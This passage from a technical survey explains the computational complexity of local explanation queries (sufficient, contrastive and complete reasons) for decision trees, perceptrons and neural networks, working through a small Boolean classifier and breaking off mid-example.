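# The Computational Complexity of Local Explanation Queries Across Model Classes

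## The models, the complexity classes and a running example

The computational complexity of local explanation queries, a topic in explainable machine learning, is the amount of computation needed to explain why a classifier gave a particular input its label. A classifier takes a list of feature values, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns a label, such as "grant" or "refuse". A local explanation query is a precise question about one such decision, rather than about the classifier's behaviour in general. Two examples are which entries were enough to settle the decision and what the applicant would have had to change to get a different one. The trained classifier and the input are given, and the computation needed to answer the query depends greatly on whether the classifier is a decision tree, a linear model or a neural network.

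Practitioners commonly believe that trees and linear models are more interpretable than deep networks. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) asked whether this belief has a counterpart in complexity theory, which classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them. Most definitions of interpretability depend on what people find understandable, which is subjective, but the difficulty of a fixed question about a model can be proved. They give the example of a journal that uses a classifier to reject papers. The editor might tell a rejected author which small revision would have led to acceptance, which of the paper's features ensured rejection regardless of the rest, or what share of papers with those features the journal accepts. Barceló and colleagues formalized each kind of reply as an "explainability query" and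 worked out how hard it is to answer for three kinds of model. They use low complexity as a stand-in for interpretability, without claiming that it is the right definition.

### Instances, partial inputs and completions

Most of this literature treats a classifier as a Boolean function f: {0,1}ⁿ → {0,1}, with n binary features and a binary output. This restriction simplifies the proofs. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) also adopt it in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, and note that many of their results carry over to real-valued inputs.

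An instance is a complete input, a vector of n zeros and ones. It is positive if f outputs 1 on it and negative otherwise. A partial input leaves some features open, marked ⊥, and its completions are all the instances that fill in those features. A partial input with m open features has 2ᵐ completions. Thirty open features give more than a billion, so checking completions one by one soon becomes impractical, and the interesting question is when a faster method exists.

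One small classifier serves as the example from here on:

f = x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4))

It outputs 1 when x1 is 1 and either x2 is 1 or both x3 and x4 are 1. Five of the 16 instances are positive: the four in which x1 and x2 are both 1, and (1,0,1,1). *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) uses a function with the same positive instances as a toy classifier for common hollyhocks, where x1 stands for deciduous foliage, x2 for heart-shaped leaves, x3 for large flowers and x4 for a light green stem.

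Two positive instances, (1,1,1,1) and (1,1,0,0), will come up repeatedly. In (1,1,1,1), the condition inside the brackets is satisfied both by x2 alone and by x3 and x4 together. In (1,1,0,0), only x2 satisfies it. Both instances are completions of the partial input (1,1,⊥,⊥), whose four completions are all positive. The partial input (1,⊥,⊥,⊥) has eight completions, five positive and three negative.

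### Trees, diagrams, perceptrons and networks

A binary decision diagram is a directed graph without cycles. Each inner node is labeled with a feature and has two outgoing edges, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1, and each leaf is labeled with an output. Classification starts at the root and at each node follows the edge that matches the instance's value for that feature, until it reaches a leaf, which gives the output. A free binary decision diagram (FBDD) is one in which no path from the root to a leaf tests the same feature twice. A decision tree is an FBDD whose graph is a tree, so paths that separate never rejoin. The size of a diagram is its number of edges.

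The tree for f first tests x1 and outputs 0 if x1 is 0. If x1 is 1, it tests x2 and outputs 1 if x2 is 1. If x2 is 0, it tests x3 and outputs 0 if x3 is 0. If x3 is 1, it tests x4 and outputs the value of x4. The tree has four inner nodes and eight edges.

Freeness makes it easy to check whether a diagram outputs 1 on any instance. An FBDD never tests a feature twice on a path, so each path from root to leaf has an instance that follows it, and the check only requires finding a path to a leaf labelled 1. In an unrestricted diagram, a path may require x1 = 0 near the top and x1 = 1 further down, so no instance follows it. Finding a path to a leaf labelled 1 without such contradictions is in general as hard as the satisfiability problem described below.

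A perceptron is a linear classifier. It has a weight wᵢ for each feature and a bias b, and it outputs 1 exactly when w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b ≥ 0. Since the bias can move to the other side as a threshold, f is the perceptron

3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5.

With x1 = 0, the left side is at most 4. With x1 = 1, the other features must contribute 2, either from x2 alone or from x3 and x4 together.

A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, stacks such weighted sums. Layer i takes the vector h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ from the layer below and computes h⁽ⁱ⁾ = g(h⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾W⁽ⁱ⁾ + b⁽ⁱ⁾), where W⁽ⁱ⁾ is a matrix of rational weights, b⁽ⁱ⁾ is a vector of biases and h⁽⁰⁾ is the instance itself. The function g is the ReLU, max(0, z), in the hidden layers and a step in the output layer, equal to 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. Engineers usually train such networks with a smooth sigmoid at the output, but replacing it with a step doesn't change the trained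 classifier's decisions, which depend only on the sign of z. A perceptron is an MLP without hidden layers. One MLP for f has a single hidden layer with the units max(0, x1), max(0, x2) and max(0, x3 + x4 − 1), where the third unit equals 1 only when x3 and x4 are both 1. With output weights 2, 1 and 1 and output bias −3, the network agrees with f on all 16 instances.

The size of a perceptron or MLP is the total number of binary digits in its weights and biases. A weight of one million adds only about twenty digits, so a procedure whose running time grows in proportion to the value of the weights, rather than their number of digits, counts as exponential.

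Barceló and colleagues chose FBDDs, perceptrons and ReLU MLPs because other authors often place trees, linear models and deep networks at the extremes of interpretability. Later studies, including *Hard to Explain* (2024) and the one by Bassan and colleagues, used the same three classes, which is largely why results from separate papers can appear in one table.

### One function, several representations

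The tree and the perceptron above compute the same function, as do many other models. Audemard and colleagues write their hollyhock classifier as a decision list that outputs 1 if x1 and x2 are both 1; otherwise 0 if x1 is 0; otherwise 1 if x3 and x4 are both 1; and otherwise 0. They also write it as a random forest, as two kinds of neural network and as a DNF formula, which is an OR of ANDs. Their DNF has four terms and fourteen literals (features or their negations), but it is equivalent to the shorter (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3 AND x4), which has five literals.

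A decision by f has the same explanations in all these versions, since the queries refer only to the function's outputs. The work of finding an explanation differs, because an algorithm has to extract it from the representation it receives, such as a tree or a list of weights. For this reason Audemard and colleagues define a classifier as a representation of a function together with a measure of the representation's size. Theorems about complexity should be read in the same way. "This query is hard for MLPs" means that it is hard when the input is an MLP, which does not imply that the functions themselves are hard to explain.

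Suppose a model is represented as a full table of all 2ⁿ instances with their outputs. Counting the positive instances then takes time proportional to the size of the input, which makes it easy by that standard, but only because the table is exponentially long. The three standard classes differ in which functions they can represent and how compactly they do so. For example, the parity function is 1 when an odd number of features are 1. An FBDD for parity needs only two nodes per feature, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". A decision tree needs 2ⁿ leaves, and no perceptron can compute parity on two or more features.

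### The complexity classes

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps is at most a constant times a fixed power of the input's length. The classes used here correspond to different questions about a Boolean formula φ, which can be f itself.

| Class | Question about φ | Answer when φ is f |
|---|---|---|
| P | What is the value of φ on this instance? | On (1,0,1,0): 0 |
| NP | Does some instance make φ true? | Yes: (1,1,0,0) |
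| coNP | Does every instance make φ true? | No: (0,0,0,0) fails |
| Σ2 | Can one set x1 and x2 so that φ is true whatever x3 and x4 are? | Yes: set both to 1 |
| Π2 | Whatever x1 and x2 are, can one set x3 and x4 so that φ is true? | No: x1 = 0 rules it out |
| #P | How many instances make φ true? | 5 |

P is the class of yes/no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. For example, a satisfying instance is a certificate that φ is satisfiable, because we can check it by evaluating φ, however long it took to find. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has such a certificate, such as an instance that makes φ false when the question is whether φ is always true.

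Σ2 and Π2 form the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes with more and more alternations between "there is" and "for all". Σ2 problems also have certificates, but checking one is a coNP problem. In the example, someone who proposes x1 = x2 = 1 still has to show that this choice works for all values of x3 and x4. Equivalently, Σ2 contains the problems that an NP procedure can solve with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that solves any NP problem in one step. Π2 is coNP with the same oracle. Explanation queries reach this level because looking for a set of features that guarantees a decision, whatever the other features are, follows the same "there is, for all" pattern.

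#P is a class of counting problems. Where NP asks if a certificate exists, #P asks for the number of certificates. The output is a number rather than a yes or no, so strictly speaking #P does not sit on the same ladder, as Barceló and colleagues point out in a footnote. There is nonetheless a good sense in which it lies above: by a theorem of Toda, an algorithm with an oracle for #P could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy in polynomial time.

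Reductions are used to place a new problem among these classes. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that turns any input of A into an input of B with the same answer, so a fast method for B gives one for A. A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Some authors allow a looser kind of reduction, which may call the method for B many times. Audemard and colleagues use this kind because the answer to several of their queries is an explanation or a number instead of a yes or no.

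One reduction underlies most of the hardness results for neural networks. Barceló and colleagues show how to turn any Boolean formula, or any circuit of logic gates, into an equivalent MLP in polynomial time. A ReLU unit computes NOT x as max(0, 1 − x), and it computes the AND of m inputs as max(0, x1 + … + xm − (m − 1)), which is 1 if all inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. OR follows from these two, since x OR y equals NOT (NOT x AND NOT y). Units that copy a value to the next layer keep the layers aligned, and a final step unit applied to 2z − 1, where z is the computed value of the formula, gives the output. A formula is satisfiable exactly when its network outputs 1 on at least one instance, so deciding whether an MLP has such an instance is NP-hard. The problem is also in NP, with the instance as certificate, so it is NP-complete. For a perceptron the same problem is trivial, because the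 weighted sum is largest when the features with positive weight are 1 and the rest are 0, and it is enough to check whether that sum reaches the threshold.

### What "hard" assumes

No one has proved that an NP-complete problem lacks a polynomial-time algorithm. The theorems show that no such algorithm exists if P ≠ NP. Each comparison of classes needs its own assumption of this kind. For instance, saying that a Σ2-complete query is harder than an NP-complete one assumes NP ≠ coNP, which is a stronger claim than P ≠ NP. If P = NP, the whole polynomial hierarchy would collapse to P, and every yes/no query in this literature that lies in the hierarchy would have a polynomial-time algorithm. That algorithm might still be too slow to use, as Axios' *AI’s assault on the impossible* (2026) cautions about any future proof of P = NP. As far as anyone knows, exact counting could stay hard even if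 P = NP.

Most researchers believe the classes are distinct, and recent news has not settled the question. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP about how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, writes that researchers have regarded this problem as a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. A Chinese news report, 张 (2026), in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, says that no mathematician had yet checked Anthropic's proof in full, and that an Oxford researcher thinks P versus NP still requires new methods.

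Hardness also describes the worst case and how running time grows with input size. If a query is NP-hard for decision trees and P ≠ NP, every algorithm for it takes more than polynomial time on some trees. The trees people train may be nothing like those, and for a classifier as small as f, any query can be answered by listing the 16 instances. Barceló and colleagues count this worst-case focus among the limitations of their study, and would like a finer analysis based on the parameters that make a model difficult in practice. Studying the average case would not obviously solve this, because an average needs a probability distribution over models and inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Computational Complexity Theory* record the common observation that, without fairly specific assumptions, worst-case complexity is often the more reliable measure of difficulty.

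## Complete reasons: one formula that holds every explanation of a decision

A single decision can have several explanations. In the instance (1,1,1,1), x1 = 1 and x2 = 1 are enough to make f output 1, and so are x1 = 1, x3 = 1 and x4 = 1. Each of the sets {1,2} and {1,3,4} is a sufficient reason: while its features keep their values, the decision stands whatever the other features are. Each is also subset-minimal, because removing any one feature would lose the guarantee. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, gather all such sets into one Boolean formula, the complete reason, which is the disjunction of all subset-minimal sufficient reasons for the decision. For (1,1,1,1) it is

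(x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3 AND x4).

This happens to be f itself. The complete reason for (1,1,0,0) is only x1 AND x2, because {1,2} is the only subset-minimal sufficient reason for that input.

A sufficient reason keeps features at the values they have in the instance. If x3 is 0 in the instance, it can appear in the complete reason only as NOT x3, and if it is 1, only as x3. The complete reason is therefore monotone, meaning that no variable occurs both plain and negated. The classifier need not be monotone, as in Darwiche and Hirth's example (x AND y AND z) OR (NOT x AND NOT y AND z). At the instance (1,1,1), its only subset-minimal sufficient reason consists of all three features, so the complete reason is x AND y AND z. The classifier is also positive on (0,0,1), which doesn't satisfy this formula.

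Because of monotonicity, an input that satisfies the complete reason still satisfies it after any change that brings it closer to the instance. An input satisfies the complete reason exactly when the features it shares with the instance are enough to force the decision. Darwiche and Ji (2022), in *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, call two instances congruent if the features they share suffice for the decision. The instances (1,0,1,1) and (1,1,0,0) are both positive under f, but for different reasons. They are not congruent because they share only x1 = 1, which is not enough to force a positive decision.

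### Prime implicants and prime implicates

A term is an AND of literals, and a clause is an OR of literals. An implicant of a formula is a term whose truth guarantees that the formula is true. An implicate is a clause that is true whenever the formula is true. An implicant is prime if deleting any of its literals leaves a term that is no longer an implicant, and prime implicates are defined in the same way.

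Darwiche and Hirth prove that the prime implicants of the complete reason are exactly the subset-minimal sufficient reasons. This needs proof because a disjunction of terms can have prime implicants that are not among its terms. For example, (x AND z) OR (y AND NOT z) is true whenever x and y are both 1, whatever the value of z, so x AND y is a third prime implicant. The consensus rule derives it by taking a term with z and a term with NOT z, dropping z from both and joining what remains. In a monotone formula, no variable appears both with and without negation, so the rule never applies and every prime implicant is already one of the terms.

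Darwiche and Ji call the prime implicates of the complete reason necessary reasons, and show that they are the subset-minimal contrastive reasons, the sets of features whose change can reverse the decision while the others stay fixed. In the case of (1,1,1,1), the clause x2 OR x3 follows from the complete reason. An input that changes both features violates the clause, so what it still shares with the instance, x1 = 1 and x4 = 1, doesn't guarantee a positive decision. Some setting of x2 and x3 must then give 0. Since the clause is prime, changing only one of the two is not enough, and the setting has to be (1,0,0,1), on which f is indeed 0. (Darwiche and Hirth had used "necessary reason" for something else, a sufficient reason that is the only subset-minimal one. "Contrastive reason" avoids the clash.)

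When features take more than two values, changing every feature in a necessary reason may leave the decision unchanged. Darwiche and Ji describe an applicant whom an admissions classifier rejects, with a low SAT score, a medium grade average, a failed essay and a failed interview. One necessary reason consists of the medium grades and the failed essay. Raising the grades to high and passing the essay reverses the decision. Lowering the grades and passing the essay also violates the necessary reason, but the applicant is still rejected, for a different reason. A necessary reason requires only that at least one way of changing its features reverses the decision. Binary features can all be changed in only one way, so changing them all always reverses the decision.

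### One clause for each opposing leaf

The complete reason is simple to construct for a decision tree. Fixing a set of features at the instance's values guarantees the decision when it makes every leaf with the opposite label unreachable. To rule out a leaf, the set must contain at least one feature on which the instance departs from the path to that leaf. Each opposing leaf therefore gives one clause, which lists the instance's literals for all such features, and the complete reason is the conjunction of these clauses.

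The tree for f has three leaves labelled 0:

| Path to the leaf | Clause for (1,1,1,1) | Clause for (1,1,0,0) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = 0 | x1 | x1 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | x2 OR x3 | x2 |
| x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0 | x2 OR x4 | x2 OR NOT x3 |

The complete reason for (1,1,1,1) is therefore

x1 AND (x2 OR x3) AND (x2 OR x4),

which is equivalent to the disjunction above. No clause contains another, so all three are prime, and the minimal contrastive reasons are {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}. Multiplying the clauses out and discarding any term that contains a smaller one gives the minimal sufficient reasons {1,2} and {1,3,4}. Feature 1 is in both, which makes it a necessary feature. It also shows up as a clause with a single literal.

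For (1,1,0,0), x2 implies the third clause, so the formula reduces to x1 AND x2. This gives one minimal sufficient reason, {1,2}, and two minimal contrastive reasons, {1} and {2}, which makes both features necessary.

Negative decisions work the same way, except that the opposing leaves are those labelled 1. The instance (1,0,1,0) differs from the path x1 = 1, x2 = 1 at x2, and from the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 1 at x4, so its complete reason is NOT x2 AND NOT x4.

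Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, derive this step from a more general operation, which they name universal literal quantification. Suppose the classifier is in CNF, as an AND of clauses. One CNF for f has a clause for each 0-leaf that rules out its path:

x1 AND (NOT x1 OR x2 OR x3) AND (NOT x1 OR x2 OR NOT x3 OR x4).

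We get the complete reason for a positive instance by deleting every literal that is false in that instance. For (1,1,1,1), this removes NOT x1 twice and NOT x3 once, which leaves the formula from the table. Darwiche and Marquis prove that the deletion is correct for every CNF, not only those that come from trees. It takes linear time.

### Consensus and filtering

Darwiche and Hirth's own algorithm works on a larger class of models, the Decision-DNNF circuits (DNNF stands for "decomposable negation normal form"). These circuits consist of AND and OR gates over literals and constants. The inputs of an AND gate share no variables, and every OR gate has the form (x AND μ) OR (NOT x AND ν), where μ and ν are smaller circuits. An FBDD node that tests x becomes such an OR gate, with μ for the node's 1-branch and ν for its 0-branch, so trees and FBDDs are special cases.

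For a positive decision, the algorithm has two steps:

1. Consensus: add the input μ AND ν to every OR gate. This doesn't change the function, since the decision can't depend on x when both branches are true.
2. Filtering: replace every literal that is false in the instance with 0.

On the tree for f, the gate that tests x2 is x2 OR (NOT x2 AND B), where B stands for x3 AND x4. Filtering by (1,1,1,1) alone would delete the part with NOT x2, leave x1 AND x2 for the whole circuit and lose the reason {1,3,4}. Consensus adds B as a separate input to the gate before filtering. After filtering, the gate is x2 OR B, and the circuit correctly computes x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)).

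Consensus adds one AND gate for each OR gate and filtering goes through the circuit once, so the running time is linear in the circuit's size, even when the decision has exponentially many sufficient reasons. Explaining a negative decision requires a circuit for the classifier's negation. An FBDD can be negated by swapping its leaf labels. Darwiche and Ji point out that Decision-DNNFs cannot be negated efficiently, so the user needs a separate circuit for each label.

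The resulting circuit is monotone, which makes it easy to query. Its literals never contradict each other, so setting them all to 1 shows whether the circuit is satisfiable, and setting them all to 0 shows whether it is always true. The test for a necessary characteristic (Darwiche and Hirth's term for a necessary feature together with its value) sets that one literal to 0 and the others to 1. If the output is 0, every sufficient reason contains the characteristic. In the circuit for (1,1,1,1), setting x1 to 0 gives 0, while setting x2 to 0 gives 1, because the sufficient reason {1,3,4} does not include x2. Each test takes one pass through the circuit, so finding all necessary characteristics takes one pass per feature.

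Darwiche and Hirth also define "because" strictly: a decision is made because of some characteristics if their conjunction is the complete reason, meaning that they form the only subset-minimal sufficient reason. The test first sets the proposed literals to 1 and all others to 0 to check that they suffice, and then checks that each is necessary. By this standard, (1,1,0,0) is positive because x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. No such statement holds for (1,1,1,1), since its only necessary characteristic, x1 = 1, is not sufficient. We can still say that (1,1,1,1) would stay positive even if x2 were 0, because x1, x3 and x4 are 1. To verify this, we flip x2 and compute the complete reason of the new instance, which is x1 AND x3 AND x4.

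The same circuit helps to detect bias. Darwiche and Hirth call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as ethnicity, could reverse it. They prove that this happens exactly when every sufficient reason for the decision contains a protected feature. Suppose x2 is protected. The decision on (1,1,0,0) is then biased, but the decision on (1,1,1,1) is not, because its sufficient reason {1,3,4} doesn't include x2. However, {1,2} is also a subset-minimal sufficient reason for the second decision, and it does include x2. A protected feature in any subset-minimal sufficient reason proves that the classifier makes a biased decision on some other instance.

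### Questions that stay hard

A short complete reason can represent a very long list of minimal sufficient reasons. For example, suppose 40 features are grouped into 20 pairs, and a classifier outputs 1 when every pair contains at least one 1. An FBDD with 40 nodes computes this classifier. For the all-ones instance, the complete reason is (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) AND … AND (x39 OR x40). It has 20 prime implicates but 2²⁰ prime implicants, more than a million, because each choice of one feature per pair is a separate minimal sufficient reason. De Colnet and Marquis (2023) recall in *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* that the number of prime implicants can be exponential for decision trees too.

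A long list takes a long time to write out, so a fairer standard allows time polynomial in the combined size of the input and the list. De Colnet and Marquis give evidence that listing sufficient reasons fails even this standard. An algorithm that met it for decision trees would also meet it for a well-known hypergraph problem, which is to list all minimal sets that share an element with every set in a given collection. Whether any algorithm could do so for the hypergraph problem was a long-standing open question when they wrote. There is an algorithm for that problem that is only somewhat slower than polynomial, and it applies to the monotone CNF of a tree.

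Listing *all* prime implicants of the classifier, including those that don't fit the instance, does meet the standard for Decision-DNNFs. The method builds lists for the smaller circuits first and combines them, and no intermediate list is longer than the final one. But when the output includes only the terms that fit the instance, the method may build a long intermediate list to produce a short final one.

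For decision trees, minimal contrastive reasons are much easier to list than minimal sufficient reasons. Darwiche and Ji show that a decision has at most as many prime implicates as the tree has leaves with another label, so one can write down the clauses and drop the superfluous ones. In their experiments with a 4,365-node tree for recognizing handwritten digits, the standard method for listing all minimal sufficient reasons exceeded its 60-second limit on 622 of 1,000 test images. Where it finished, it found an average of about 1,800 reasons per image. Listing all minimal contrastive reasons took about a hundredth of a second per image and gave about 104. A smallest contrastive reason is also easy to find because it is a shortest clause, whereas finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for trees.

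### General formulas and networks

The deletion step works for any CNF, but it covers only positive decisions. A negative decision needs a CNF for the negated classifier, and negating a CNF gives a DNF. The corresponding shortcut for a DNF, deleting the terms that contradict the instance, can lose reasons. For (x AND z) OR (y AND NOT z) at the instance (1,1,1), it keeps x AND z but misses x AND y. Darwiche and Marquis show that the shortcut is correct once the DNF contains every term that consensus can produce, but there may be exponentially many such terms.

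Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time procedure can turn every formula and instance into a complete reason in the form of a monotone circuit. With such a procedure, one could decide in polynomial time whether a formula is true on every input, which is a coNP-complete problem. One would first evaluate the formula on an arbitrary instance. If the result is 0, the answer is no. If it is 1, one would build the complete reason for that instance and set all its literals to 0. The circuit then outputs 1 exactly when the empty set is a sufficient reason, which means the formula is always true. De Colnet and Marquis use the same observation to show that finding even one subset-minimal sufficient reason is NP-hard when the classifier can have any representation. Both conclusions hold for neural networks because formulas convert to MLPs in polynomial time.

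Perceptrons are an exception among models with weights. Once some features are fixed, the worst completion gives every open feature the value that lowers the weighted sum most. Each fixed feature raises this worst-case sum by an amount that doesn't depend on the others, so the complete reason is itself a linear threshold. For 3x1 + 2x2 + x3 + x4 ≥ 5 at (1,1,0,0), fixing x1 adds 3, fixing x2 adds 2, and fixing x3 or x4 at 0 adds nothing. The complete reason is therefore 3x1 + 2x2 ≥ 5, which is equivalent to x1 AND x2.

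For other models, Darwiche and Hirth rely on compilation, in which a program first converts the classifier into a tractable circuit with the same outputs. Researchers have done this for Bayesian network classifiers and some types of neural network. Every later query can reuse the circuit, but the circuit can be far larger than the original model. One decision graph in Darwiche and Ji's experiments, compiled from a Bayesian network classifier with 46 binary features, has about 3.7 million nodes.

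## Sufficient reasons: checking one, finding a minimal one, finding the smallest

Someone who asks about a decision usually wants one explanation, not a formula that contains them all. A program may have to check whether a proposed set of features is a sufficient reason, find any subset-minimal reason, or find a smallest one. These tasks can differ greatly in difficulty, even for a single model.

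For (1,1,1,1), both {1,2} and {1,3,4} are subset-minimal, but only {1,2} is smallest. The set of all four features is also a sufficient reason, because fixing every feature determines the label, but it is useless as an explanation. Barceló and colleagues are most interested in the reasons with the fewest features, because a guarantee that depends on fewer features is more informative about the decision.

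Authors use the terms differently. Marques-Silva's survey *Logic-Based Explainability* (2024) calls any set that guarantees the decision a "weak abductive explanation" and a subset-minimal one an "abductive explanation". Darwiche and Hirth reserve "sufficient reason" for the minimal sets. Barceló and colleagues apply it to every set that guarantees the decision, which is the sense used here.

### Checking a proposed set

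To check whether {1,3} is a sufficient reason for (1,1,1,1) on the tree for f, we delete the edges for x1 = 0 and x3 = 0, which no completion can follow, and see which leaves can still be reached from the root. One of them is the 0-leaf at the end of the path x1 = 1, x2 = 0, x3 = 1, x4 = 0, so {1,3} is not a sufficient reason, and (1,0,1,0) is a counterexample. For {1,2}, the only reachable leaf is labeled 1, so {1,2} is a sufficient reason.

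The same test works for every FBDD in linear time. Freeness guarantees that each path that survives the deletions has a completion that follows it. Without freeness, the test might reject a sufficient set because of a 0-leaf that no completion reaches.

For a perceptron and a positive instance, a set of features is a sufficient reason exactly when its worst completion, the one with the lowest sum, still reaches the threshold. The worst completion of {1,3} is (1,0,1,0), whose sum of 4 is below the threshold of 5, so {1,3} is not sufficient. Adding feature 4 changes the worst completion to (1,0,1,1), whose sum is exactly 5, so {1,3,4} is sufficient.

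This shortcut doesn't work for an MLP, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. For example, a network can compute x1 + x2 − 2·max(0, x1 + x2 − 1), which equals 1 when exactly one of the two features is 1. Raising x1 from 0 to 1 increases the output if x2 is 0 and decreases it if x2 is 1, so the worst value for x1 depends on x2. Larger networks can use such dependencies to encode any Boolean formula.

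Barceló and colleagues use this to prove that checking a sufficient reason is coNP-complete for MLPs. The check is coNP-hard because the empty set is a sufficient reason for a positive instance exactly when the formula is always true. The same fact makes complete reasons hard to compute for general formulas. The check is in coNP because a completion with the opposite label is a short certificate that the proposed set fails.

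Programs called neural network verifiers attempt such checks anyway, by trying to prove that a network's output stays the same over a whole range of inputs. The theorem doesn't rule out success on many of the networks people use. Marques-Silva warns against equating theoretical and practical intractability. He cites the simplex algorithm for linear programming, which takes exponential time in the worst case but hardly ever in practice, and solvers for satisfiability and integer programming, which have improved enormously over two decades.

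### Deleting features one at a time

Once we can check a set, we can find a subset-minimal reason with a short procedure, which Bassan and colleagues give in this form:

1. Start with the set S of all features.
2. Go through the features in any order. For each one, check whether S would still be a sufficient reason without it. If so, remove it from S.
3. Return S.

Here are two runs on (1,1,1,1) with different orders.

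| Check | Order 1, 2, 3, 4 | Order 4, 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | {2,3,4} fails: keep 1 | {1,2,3} suffices: remove 4 |
| 2 | {1,3,4} suffices: remove 2 | {1,2} suffices: remove 3 |
| 3 | {1,4} fails: keep 3 | {1} fails: keep 2 |
| 4 | {1,3} fails: keep 4 | {2} fails: keep 1 |
| Result | {1,3,4} | {1,2} |

The algorithm needs just one pass over the features. It keeps a feature when S without that feature is not sufficient. After that, S only shrinks, and no subset of an insufficient set is sufficient, so the algorithm could not remove that feature later either. With n features, it makes n checks instead of checking all 2ⁿ subsets.

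This takes polynomial time for FBDDs and perceptrons. For an MLP with n features, it takes only n calls to a verifier, but each call may be slow, and finding even one minimal reason is NP-hard. The argument fails for reasons that preserve the decision only with high probability, because a set that doesn't reach the required probability can have a subset that does. *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding a minimal reason of this kind is hard even for decision trees.

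The order of the features determines which minimal reason comes out. Of the 24 possible orders for (1,1,1,1), 16 lead to {1,2}. The other eight put feature 2 before both 3 and 4, and lead to {1,3,4}. We can get any minimal reason by putting all the features outside it first. Someone who would rather not see certain features in the explanation can therefore put those first.

Some order therefore produces a smallest reason, but the algorithm does not identify which one, and a bad order can produce a reason much larger than necessary. For example, take the classifier x1 OR (x2 AND x3 AND … AND x100) on the all-ones instance. Feature 1 is a sufficient reason by itself, but if the algorithm tries to remove feature 1 first, it succeeds and then has to keep the other 99.

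### Listing the minimal reasons

There may be too many minimal reasons to find a smallest one by listing them all. Bassan and colleagues state that one decision can have on the order of 2ⁿ/√n subset-minimal reasons, and as many smallest ones, where n is the number of features. One classifier that reaches this number outputs 1 when at least half of its features are 1. On the all-ones instance, every set of n/2 features is a sufficient reason and no smaller set is. That makes 184,756 minimal reasons with 20 features and about 138 billion with 40. This classifier is a perceptron whose weights are all 1, so even simple models can have this many reasons.

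A decision over n features can have at most as many minimal sufficient reasons as there are subsets of size n/2 (rounded if n is odd). This is because no minimal reason contains another, and by Sperner's theorem those subsets form the largest collection with this property. The classifier as a whole can have more prime implicants, because different instances have different ones. De Colnet and Marquis recall that some functions have on the order of 3ⁿ/n.

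Nobody can read 138 billion explanations, but a program could print them one at a time until the user has seen enough. The important measure is then the waiting time between one explanation and the next. An algorithm has polynomial delay if this time is always polynomial in the size of the model, however long the list is. In *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020), Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues give such an algorithm for listing the minimal sufficient reasons of linear classifiers.

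It isn't hard to see why perceptrons allow it. In (1,1,1,1), fixing the features adds 3, 2, 1 and 1 to the worst-case sum, and a reason has to collect at least 5. We go through the features from the largest contribution to the smallest and decide for each whether to include it, stopping as soon as the sum reaches 5:

- Including 1 and 2 gives 5, which yields {1,2}.
- Including 1 and leaving out 2 means that 3 and 4 must both go in, which yields {1,3,4}.
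- Leaving out 1 caps the sum at 4, so we can abandon that branch at once.

A branch leads to a minimal reason exactly when the features not yet considered could still raise the sum to the threshold. If they can, adding them in order until the sum reaches it gives a minimal reason, because the last feature added has the smallest contribution and the sum falls short without it. The search therefore spends little time on branches without one.

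Listing appears to be harder for decision trees, since a fast listing algorithm for them would also solve the open hypergraph problem described earlier. To show this, de Colnet and Marquis take a collection of sets of features and build a tree from it. For each set, the tree outputs 0 on the input with zeros at that set's features and ones elsewhere. It outputs 1 on all other inputs.

For the collection {1}, {2,3} and {2,4}, the tree outputs 0 only on (0,1,1,1), (1,0,0,1) and (1,0,1,0). To guarantee the label of (1,1,1,1), we have to rule out all three inputs, so we must fix at least one feature from each set. The minimal choices are {1,2} and {1,3,4}, the same reasons as for f. The minimal sufficient reasons of the constructed tree are always the minimal sets that meet every set in the collection, so a method that lists these reasons also lists those minimal sets.

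This evidence is weaker than a proof of NP-hardness. For trees, the problem has an algorithm that is only somewhat slower than polynomial time, so if it were NP-hard, every problem in NP would have such an algorithm too, which would be surprising.

### The smallest reason in a tree

The problem of finding a smallest reason has a yes/no version: given a model, an instance and a number k, is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? For FBDDs this is in NP, because a set of k features is a certificate that we can check in linear time. Barceló and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete, and that the hardness already arises for decision trees. (If k is a small constant, one can simply check all sets of k features, of which there are about nᵏ.)

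The reduction starts from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether a directed acyclic graph has a dominating set of at most k vertices. A set D of vertices is dominating if every vertex outside D has an incoming edge from a vertex in D.

The reduction turns each vertex into a feature. It orders the vertices so that every edge leads from an earlier vertex to a later one, then builds a tree that tests them from last to first. As long as the values are 1, the tree goes on to the next vertex. If it meets a 0 at some vertex v, it leaves this chain and outputs 1 if some vertex with an edge into v has the value 1, and 0 otherwise. If it never meets a 0, it outputs 1. The instance to explain is all ones.

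Consider four vertices a, b, c and d with edges from a to b, from a to c and from c to d. The tree works as follows:

- If d = 0, output the value of c.
- Otherwise, if c = 0, output the value of a.
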